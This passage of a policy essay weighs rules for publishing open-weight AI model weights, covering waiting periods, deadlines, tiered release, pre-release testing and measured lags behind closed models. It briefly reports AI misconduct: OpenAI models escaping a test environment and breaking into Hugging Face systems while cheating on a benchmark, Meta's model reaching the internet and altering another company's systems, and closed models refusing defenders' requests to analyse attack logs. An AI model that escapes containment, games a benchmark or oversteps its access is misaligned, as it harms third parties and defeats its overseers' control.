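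Open-weight models still trail closed ones, but by much less than Ngo wanted. If a developer would otherwise publish a model as soon as it was finished, a waiting period adds its full length to the existing lag. A 90-day wait would raise a three-month lag to about six months. Restoring Ngo's one year would take a nine-month wait, and reaching two years would take 21 months, if every leading open-weight developer complied. American policy is not moving this way. Tech Brew reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for testing models before release excludes open-weight models.

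### When the wait should end

Marks would end the waiting period when the defences are ready, even if that takes a decade. Ngo would end it on a fixed date, because red tape and special interests could otherwise prolong it indefinitely. However, the defences may not be ready by that date.

A fixed waiting period can be far too short, as SHA-1 shows. Dark Reading's *Google's SHA-1 Countdown Clock Could Undermine Enterprise Security* argued that many companies could not replace the function in 90 days, and asked Google to hold the code back for longer. NIST, the US standards agency, wants the last uses phased out by the end of 2030, more than 13 years after Google's announcement. But the most exposed uses ended sooner. The main browser makers had already said they would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates by 2017.

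The best evidence for a fixed date comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies. For more than a decade, its researchers let the companies decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day limit, and from February 2015 it allowed 14 extra days if a fix was about to arrive. Between then and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra time. The other 60, about 3%, became public without a fix. Google granted longer extensions in ten cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown.

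Project Zero's record is strong, but the same record might not be good enough for AI models. Failing to prepare for 3% of cases is tolerable with software flaws but might not be with dangerous models. Project Zero usually publishes one part of an attack, and a criminal still has to do a lot of work to make it usable. A published model is a finished tool that might help with thousands of attacks.

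People disagree about how bad a missed date would be. Lambert (2026) had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, had become open-weight in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this earlier argument but was nervous about it.

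A conditional period sets no date by which the defences must be finished, a problem that Project Zero's limit solved. Marks admits that companies could delay indefinitely and suggests that the government fine them. Fines would help with a DNA supplier that refuses to screen orders, but not with an official who is afraid to certify a model. Such an official may face a public inquiry for approving a model too early, but probably not for waiting another year.

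Conditions can also be abandoned under pressure. One person who replied to Marks imagined a developer promising that four years would be enough to build biological defences, then pushing for publication after four years even though the defences weren't ready.

A fixed waiting period works for software flaws, which companies can usually fix within months if they have to, but it is poorly suited to engineered pandemics, because nobody can promise a defence by a given date and a single failure could kill millions.

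### Objections to Marks

Several respondents doubted that society could defend itself against everything a model might do. One suggested that it is much easier to build a chatbot that people fall in love with than to stop them falling in love with it. Another asked what would happen if the only real defence against biological weapons were to monitor the entire internet. Marks's rule would keep such a model private, while Ngo's fixed period makes no provision for this case. But the more general a model's abilities are, the more likely it is to have at least one use that nobody can defend against, and Marks concedes that the rule could turn into a ban "with extra steps". Marks still sees an advantage in a rule that becomes strict if safety researchers are right about the dangers and lenient if supporters of open source are right.

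Testers may also miss dangers, which is the main reason Marks only half endorsed the proposal. A small team has to anticipate what millions of users will try, often with no better tools than those users have. Releasing the model to the public through a monitored service first would help, because the developer could see how people misused it while it could still cut off their access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes stages of this kind. The company also trained versions of its own Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, and found that they added no dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open-weight models. This is useful evidence about models behind the frontier, but tests of a frontier model would have no such comparison to rely on.

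The hardest objection to answer is that later tools can make an old model dangerous. A model that is safe when used with today's best closed model may not be safe with next year's, and new fine-tuning methods could add abilities that testers never saw. One reply put the chance of a sudden jump in capability at perhaps 1% to 5% and suggested accepting it, since other AI risks were probably larger. Another proposed a safety margin based on how much such methods have improved models in the past. Both replies are reasonable for fraud and hacking, but a 5% chance is high if the harm could be a pandemic.

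Some people who replied feared that the paperwork would stop everyone except large companies from publishing. Marks would apply the rule only to models whose original training used more than a set amount of computing power, which would spare most people who fine-tune existing models.

### One rule with both limits

A law could combine the two kinds of waiting period with a publication deadline. It would set a minimum wait *W* after completion (*f*) and a deadline *D* after release (*r*). If a regulator identified a serious harm and a defence that was on its way, it could move both limits back by an extension *E*. The publication date *p* would then have to satisfy

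*f* + *W* + *E* ≤ *p* ≤ *r* + *D* + *E*.

If a publication window ran from 1 July to 1 April of the next year, for example, a three-month extension would move it to 1 October through 1 July.

The model would be published on schedule unless the regulator extended the delay. Each extension would expire unless the regulator renewed it with evidence of progress, much as Project Zero grants a 14-day extension only when a company has committed to a fix. For catastrophic harms with no defence in sight, the regulator would need a separate legal power to withhold the weights for as long as the danger lasted. Ngo's worry about special interests would apply fully to that power, so the law should define those harms narrowly.

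The deadline would still not apply to a model that the developer never released. One way to close this gap comes from a proposal about AI development. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) explains that Dario Amodei wants companies to wait, perhaps for 60 days, before using a new model to train its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the public can use the model. Patel is concerned with access rather than weights, but his condition would give a developer a strong reason to release its best model, which would start the publication deadline.

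An extension of the waiting period should also end once anyone can download a comparable model from another developer. Holding back the weights would then protect very few people, and the developer would lose users to a rival that had not waited.

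## The case for leaving publication to developers

Many technology companies support open-weight models without asking for a law requiring publication. They want developers to stay free to publish, and some want public money to help. This position serves the public only if enough companies publish voluntarily.

### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, and officials in Washington began discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI. A week later, on 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter asking American policymakers to support open-weight models. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter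 never mentions China. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open weights.

The signatories argue that open weights increase competition among cloud, chip and application companies as well as model developers. A start-up or university can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and can save expensive frontier models for the few problems that need them. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. These claims are reasonable for open-weight models in general, but the signatories give no figures for any of them.

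Supporters of publishing weights concede that developers lose control of weights once they are published, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if an economy relies on a few of them, the failure of any one could cause widespread disruption.

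An incident that same month partly supports this. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), closed commercial models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. Defenders clearly benefit from a model that won't refuse such requests. But the open models already available were good enough, so the incident is weaker evidence for publishing frontier models. Closed developers could also offer vetted defenders a version that refuses fewer requests.

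OpenAI and Google were missing from the first list of signatories, which some journalists emphasised. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* presented the letter as the rest of the industry opposing the closed-model leaders. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, Lü (2026) interpreted OpenAI's absence as a defence of its commercial position. OpenAI and Google had both signed by the end of the weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted OpenAI among 32 signatories on 25 July. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270, with Amazon and SpaceX among the later names.

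The letter's signatories neither ask for a duty to publish nor argue against one. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, avoid premature restrictions, and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models. None of them promises to publish anything, which made the letter easy to sign for companies that sell mostly closed models. Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that wants regulators to support open models as a means of defence, and said that the world needs both open and closed models.

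### Brooks's case against precaution

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, saw OpenAI and Meta settling into a habit of publishing only models already behind the frontier. He worried that new laws would make this permanent. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss two days before releasing GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future ones closed.

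Brooks accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But the developer's safeguards are only one barrier to misuse. A fraudster still has to get past a bank that can block the payment, and someone trying to make a pathogen still needs a DNA supplier. Laws that focus on the model also burden open developers most, because they can't see who is using their published weights. A closed developer can monitor its customers to meet a licensing rule or limit its liability. Exempting cheaper models doesn't help frontier developers, whose models exceed the limits.

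Brooks would allow powerful open models by default. A government could restrict a model only if the model posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce, and only on evidence that deserved some confidence. If one team estimated a 1% chance of disaster after controlled trials and another guessed the same figure, Brooks would give the first estimate more weight.

This is a sensible rule for most technologies, because a regulator who waits too long can usually still act. Brooks compares AI with groceries and electricity, but shops can recall food and a utility can cut off a power line. With model weights, strong evidence may arrive only after publication, when it is too late to act on it. Brooks also wrote in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but less than a year later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had published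 those models, anyone with enough hardware could have tried the same kind of attack elsewhere.

Brooks does not want companies to publish everything. If necessary, the law could require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and record their reasons for releasing the model. Brooks would also accept restrictions on software designed for crime.

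The argument's bigger problem is commercial. Brooks fears "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies. But Brooks also admits that frontier models may cost so much that only companies with another lucrative business will give them away, and perhaps only for a while. A company with no commercial reason to publish will not do so just because legal obstacles are removed.

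### Why companies publish and why they stop

Companies often publish weights because it helps them sell something else. Nvidia benefits from every model that needs its chips. Lü reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the research, computing and developer tools around them, partly to make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft rents out the computing power to run open models, and doing so also makes it less dependent on OpenAI, in which it is a major shareholder. Meta's free models make it harder for competitors to charge high prices. Investors like open weights because few start-ups can afford to train their own large model.

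Other developers publish to attract users. Asianet Newsable described xAI's release of Grok 2.5 as an attempt to win over developers and narrow the gap with OpenAI and Google. Competitors can also pressure a company to publish. Jiang reports in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, believed free Chinese models were attracting American businesses and universities and pushing American developers to respond.

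The same calculation can lead a company to stop publishing its models, especially if it makes its money by selling access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter appeared, and Axios notes that cheap open models could reduce their profit margins. Meta once called open source a way to control its own destiny, but later cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to hold back its most capable models. Outsiders can't tell how much of that decision was about safety rather than money.

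Voluntary publication is most dependable for models that the developer does not need to sell, and there are many of these. Moonshot AI keeps open-weight users close to the frontier though no law requires it to, which is the best argument for leaving publication to developers. This is less reassuring to American officials who would rather not depend on Chinese companies, and outside researchers still cannot get the weights of the closed models that most need checking.

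### xAI's promise

Voluntary publication should be easiest for older models, because a company loses less by giving them away. xAI is the clearest test of this, since it voluntarily published two older models and then set a date for publishing a third.

| Model | First offered to users | Weights published | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | About 4 months | Apache 2.0 |
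| Grok 2.5 | 2024 (Grok 2 launched that August) | August 2025 | 8 to 12 months | xAI Community License |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Apparently not yet; promised for about February 2026 | Over 21 months so far | None yet |

xAI was generous with Grok 1. It released all 314 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the files as the raw base model, before any training for conversation. Users therefore did not get the chatbot itself.

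xAI published Grok 2.5, which the download page calls Grok 2, as a ready-to-use model but attached more conditions. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Grok 2* records no training code and no information about the training data. The November 2025 version of the licence (xAI, 2025) allows research and non-commercial use, and permits commercial use only if the company follows xAI's acceptable-use policy. It bars anyone from using the model or its outputs to train another general-purpose model, except to fine-tune Grok itself. Under a later clause, the agreement places no restrictions on the use of outputs, so it may be unclear which clause applies.

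The licence is also revocable, and it ends immediately if the user breaks its terms or sues anyone for infringement over the model. The user must then delete every copy. This weakens the competitive benefit of publication without doing much about misuse, because a criminal could ignore a requirement that would bind a business with a product built on Grok 2. xAI's *Grok 2* download page shows fewer than 8,000 downloads a month and no hosting company offering the model, though the model's age may explain this as well as the licence does. A law requiring companies to publish weights would have to set the licence terms, or a developer could comply and still deter most legitimate users.

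When Musk announced the Grok 2.5 release in August 2025, he also wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", as quoted in The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5, promises Grok 3 in 6 months*. That put the release around February 2026. That month, someone asked on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and Musk replied "Yes", according to TechBriefly. In July 2026, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reported that the model was still unpublished. xAI appears not to have released it by early December, about nine months after the promised date.

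xAI would probably lose little by publishing Grok 3. *xAI models*, an independent list of the company's products, marks the model as retired, and several newer versions have replaced it. Publication might still reveal something about those versions if they share its design. The company can publish quickly when it wants to. In July 2026, users discovered that its programming tool, Grok Build, could upload entire folders from their computers, in one reported case including a password database. By the next day, xAI had released the tool's code under Apache 2.0, as Willison (2026) described in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Grok 3 was still unpublished when SpaceX signed the open letter soon afterwards.

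This example covers one company and one loosely worded promise, so it can't show how often developers keep their word. xAI also published two large models that nobody could have forced it to release. But a start-up that had planned to build on Grok 3 in February 2026 would still be waiting, with no obvious way to hold the company to its date. A rule requiring publication twelve months after release would have set a deadline in that same month, and so would have required no more of xAI than Musk had already offered.

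### Antitrust protection in return for publication

A company is more likely to keep a promise if it loses something by breaking it. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer suggest a way to arrange this. They complain that American companies publish weights voluntarily and one release at a time, so software developers cannot plan around the next one. The leading AI companies, meanwhile, want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they work together on security, because they are particularly worried about Chinese companies stealing or distilling their models.

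Gupta, Fuller and Speer would give developers the protection only if they published capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation. They expect competition between hosting companies to lower prices, as it already does for Chinese models.

This trade goes further than leaving developers free to publish, but a company could still decline the protection and keep all its models closed. The developer would also get something valuable that it does not already have, which was missing from the comparison with patents. If Congress made the protection depend on meeting the schedule, a company in xAI's position would lose it by missing a date.

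The companies may not think legal protection is worth having to publish their models. They want to cooperate partly to prevent distillation, which publication would make easier. The deal would suit them better if they only had to publish older or smaller models, but then the public might get very little. A company could release weak models on time while using its legal protection to coordinate with its closest competitors. Congress could prevent this by defining "capable" relative to each company's own products, for example by requiring every published model to match the best one the company was selling a year earlier.

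## The case for testing first and withholding dangerous models

A model's age is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. A model that can show an amateur how to make a virus is still dangerous a year after release unless somebody has built a defence by then, while one that drafts good contracts is harmless from the start. Some people therefore want publication to depend on what a model can do. Developers could publish most models as soon as they had tested them, but the law might never let them publish a few dangerous ones.

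The case for withholding models is strongest when they could help someone make biological weapons. Dario Amodei fears that a capable enough model could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. A twelve-month deadline could run out long before that defence was ready. A developer who withholds a safe model by mistake can also correct this by publishing it later, whereas a dangerous model can't be recalled once it is published.

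Each developer currently decides alone whether to publish a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks don't measure the risk Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been much less useful to a weapon-maker. But outsiders couldn't check, because Anthropic had not disclosed its tests or thresholds.

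### Amodei's statement

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the July open letter. Amodei explained why in a statement on Anthropic's website, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed this too, because the people likely to launch attacks are not legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse.

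Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether models are open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army. Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Open weights matter for these risks because the developer can't monitor or withdraw them.

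The statement proposes that the US government keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation. It also proposes that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and hopes China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

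Amodei does not specify who would run the tests, what result would count as a failure, or what would legally happen to a model that failed. Amodei thinks wide access to model weights is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and wants tests to settle the matter. That is a good argument for testing, but not a reason to restrict a model that passes.

### Masnick's reply

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thought the conditions were a disguised ban. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that Anthropic wants to prohibit whatever makes open models good.

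If tests can find a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, also acting against distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only handicaps cheaper competitors, according to a Techdirt article (2026). This is a fair objection when the concern is misuse. But Amodei proposes acting against distillation mostly because of the military danger. Tests before public release can't address that danger, because an army can use a model that is never released.

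Masnick's argument about competition is stronger. Amodei himself says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so ending distillation would probably leave everyone who relies on open models with weaker ones. It is uncertain how much weaker, because that depends on how much the Chinese models rely on distillation. Masnick doubts that Moonshot AI could have distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had not been available for long.

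Masnick also expects compulsory testing to become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei's exemption would spare most small developers, but not one that built a frontier model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

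Masnick's reply is weakest on biology. Masnick points out that programmers often fix flaws faster in open software than in secret software, and sees little evidence that AI is different. That comparison works for a flaw that somebody can patch within days, but not for a virus whose vaccine takes much longer. Masnick dismisses the virus example as fear-mongering without answering it.

### The same tests for open and closed models

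The US government has not adopted Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. Its voluntary framework of August 2026 covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and officials had not clearly defined either condition. A company could therefore publish a model's weights to avoid the 30-day review before release, during which it would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs.

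In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, uses Meta's models to show how odd this result is. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test that an outside company had set up wrongly, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The framework would then not apply to that model, although it would apply to an equally capable closed model, over which Meta would have more control.

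MacCarthy would review both open and closed models and ban those that fail. The usual objection is that testing open models is pointless because people can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this is a weak answer because the developer of a closed model can watch for attempts and stop them. A better answer is to test the open model with its safeguards already removed, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, so that passing depends on the model's capabilities rather than its refusals.

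The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That would bring in American developers more easily than Chinese ones, because the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that China "doesn't care about that".

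### Tiered release

Test results can justify partial access to a model, as well as full release or withholding. Under tiered release, developers give more people greater access as the evidence of the model's safety improves.

Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this with UK Biobank, which shares medical data with approved researchers who have to keep it secure. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that doesn't give them the weights. If even these arrangements were unsafe, the developer would not release the model.

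The evidence would be a safety case, a structured argument that sets out precise claims about the model's safety and the test results supporting each one. National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues want common international standards eventually, but think formal bodies such as ISO move too slowly to wait for. Developers would apply the standards at first, and governments could later write them into law. The proposal gives no actual thresholds, so two regulators could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

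Verified downloads are also riskier for models than for medical databases, because each approved researcher has a complete working copy and one leak has the same effect as publication. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. A sandbox is much safer, but researchers depend on whoever runs it.

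Thinking Machines has a more detailed set of stages, and would use each one to prepare for wider access:

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Send requests to the model | Find weaknesses and patch systems early |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the model on the provider's servers | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the model's internal workings | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model can do at worst |
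| The public | Use a monitored service | Reveal patterns of misuse while the company can still respond |
| Anyone | Download the weights | Let people run, study and change the model themselves |

Anthropic did something like the first stage when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Letting users fine-tune a model on the provider's servers is riskier than only letting them send it requests, because they can change the model's behaviour more, though the provider still controls access to the model.

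At each point, Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The company ran its own tests on its Inkling model for dangerous knowledge, harmful requests and harmful content in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of the four found that Inkling would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models or, where they assessed safeguards, that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker.

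The company decides when to move from one stage to the next. It admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify or stop a move, but promises more detailed criteria later. Until then, outsiders can see what it tested but can't predict what result would make it keep a model closed. Özcan and colleagues would move much of that judgement to public institutes, which is better for a law because a company that wants to publish a model shouldn't also judge its own test results.

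### Limits tied to Chinese models

Thinking Machines judged Inkling by comparing it with models anyone could already download. OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI tested the model by fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks, then published it because it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models.

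A government could turn this comparison into a rule. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly planning to make it easier to publish American models up to the level of the leading Chinese open ones. No official text of the plan appears to be public. Semafor reported that month that a senior White House official had hinted at further executive action on open-source models, and that Reflection AI, an American developer, had proposed a new framework for them. The testing framework that followed in August exempted open models, so such a limit would matter only if officials later extended the framework to cover them.

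A relative limit like this one differs from a limit on absolute danger. Let *d* be the help that a new model could give with some serious harm if its safeguards were removed, *b* the help available from the best model that anyone can already download, and *T* the most help that a regulator considers tolerable. A relative limit allows publication if *d* ≤ *b*, and an absolute limit allows it if *d* ≤ *T*.

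An absolute limit and a relative limit give different results when a new model's danger, *d*, lies between that of the models already public, *b*, and the absolute threshold, *T*. A relative limit is based on marginal risk, the harm that a publication adds to what people can already do. If today's open models are all fairly harmless, a relative limit blocks a new model that is slightly more capable but still safe. If a very dangerous model is already public, a relative limit allows another one like it, while an absolute limit blocks it. Blocking it would achieve little, because an attacker could download the older model.

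The relative limit is practical for a country that can't control foreign developers, but it lets those developers set the country's level of risk. If a Chinese company published a model that could design pathogens, American companies would be free to publish equally dangerous ones, even though nobody had judged this safe. The limit can also rise gradually if regulators tolerate small increases. If each new model could be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, the limit would be about 63% higher after ten releases that each reached it (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

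To set a sensible relative limit, the regulator would also need to compare models separately on biology, hacking and other dangerous skills, and stop publication of a model that exceeds the limit on any of them. A limit based only on general ability would require Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5.2 closed, because it scores above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would let Amazon publish its Ergo model, which scores below, even though a model with a lower general score may be more capable in virology.

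### When a model fails its tests but the deadline arrives

A publication deadline without exceptions requires the developer to publish even if the tests have gone badly. Özcan and colleagues hold that a model that can't be released safely "must not be released at all", and Thinking Machines says that its stages don't automatically end in open weights. Anyone who accepts either position has to reject such a deadline.

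Exempting models that fail the test from publication would give a company that earns its money from a closed model a reason to want to fail. The company also knows better than anyone how to bring out the model's worst behaviour. Masnick already accuses Anthropic of crying wolf as a marketing strategy. With an exemption, the same warnings would also keep Anthropic's weights away from competitors.

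An exemption based on absolute danger could easily cover most of the models the rule is meant to release. Competitors most want the most capable models, which are also the most likely to fail a safety test. As models improve, more of them would cross a fixed threshold, unless defences improved quickly enough for regulators to raise it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may end up beyond any safe tier, leaving most of the world without access to them. That would defeat the purpose of a deadline for anyone who wants one in order to break up the power of a few companies.

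A relative exemption would cover fewer models under a long deadline than under a short one. Under Gold's same-day rule, it would cover any new model that was ahead of every open model in a dangerous skill, which would probably include the leading closed models. With a twelve-month deadline and open models about three months behind, most closed models would have lost their lead well before publication was due. The exemption would then apply mainly to models with unusual dangers that open models had not yet matched.

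The law also has to say what happens if testing isn't finished when the weights are due to be published. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a proposed American framework for testing models before release. The government's testing body, CAISI, could not block a release under that framework, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The tests would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff. If the same rule applied to weights, a shortage of testers could lead to untested weights being published, which can't be undone. If weights were instead withheld until testing finished, a company could keep its model closed by being slow to cooperate. Withholding them is still safer, with fines for delays that developers cause, as long as the testing body has enough staff to finish.

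A developer should also face some burden when its model fails the tests. Instead of exempting the developer completely, the law could require it to open the model as far as the test results allowed, for example by giving vetted researchers access to the model's internal workings and letting customers fine-tune it on a monitored service. Safety researchers would gain a good deal from this. Competitors would gain less because they would still depend on the developer, so a partial exemption suits a law meant to enable outside scrutiny better than one meant to lower prices.

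Developers could also publish a safer version of the model. Thinking Machines describes early research in which developers removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The resulting models did worse on tests of harmful abilities and about as well on unrelated ones. The company thinks this may work for biology because much of the dangerous knowledge comes from particular documents, though a very capable model might work out what is missing. It seems less promising for hacking, which relies more on general programming skill. The developer would also have to remove the documents before the main training run, when it wouldn't yet know whether the full model would fail testing.

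## What a delay of three, twelve or twenty-four months would change

Mandatory publication gives the public a better model only if it happens before someone else publishes an equally good one. Others now take two to seven months to do this for most skills. A three-month delay might therefore release leading models, while a twelve-month delay would mostly release models the public could already match. A longer delay also gives defenders more time to prepare, but only up to a point.

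### How researchers measure the lag

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as breaking a cipher or working out how a program works. A data analyst could manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

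AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out a little under seven months earlier. Together, the two kinds of test gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI has more confidence in the short tasks, partly because it has only a few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

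The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag in October. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combined several hacking benchmarks into one index. GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability is shorter; Epoch AI put it at an average of four months for the first part of 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

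Raschka measures a model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day that a publicly available closed model had the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published it on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows between open releases and falls when a new one appears, so two accurate estimates made a month apart can differ by a month.

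### Why the estimates differ

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and may train on similar ones, deliberately or not. If so, public scores understate the lag, and people with unusual tasks will notice a bigger gap than the rankings suggest.

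The lag of open models also varies by skill. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* found an average lag of just under five months across 18 measures. In coding, the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown on most other measures. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail by about seven months at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

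Testers disagree on whether hacking is a strong or weak point for open models. CAISI, the US government's testing body, rated GLM-5.2 as similar to a closed model from six months earlier in general ability, but to one from only four months earlier in hacking. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, that open models lag further in hacking than in general ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai's own results, its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of exploiting such flaws.

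A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 already scored 60. A lag can be converted into a difference in ability if the rate of progress is known. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research which found that open models trail by about 5.7 months in hacking. The length of hacking task that the leading models can complete doubles in that time, so open models can handle tasks about half as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference.

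Most of these estimates also measure the gap from a closed model's public release, although the company has usually had the model for some time by then. If the company used a model internally for *u* months before release, and an open-weight model matched it *L* months after release, the true gap was *L* + *u*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how large this effect can be. Raschka's method doesn't count the model because Anthropic held it back from general release in April 2026 over its hacking skills, but Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce that jump.

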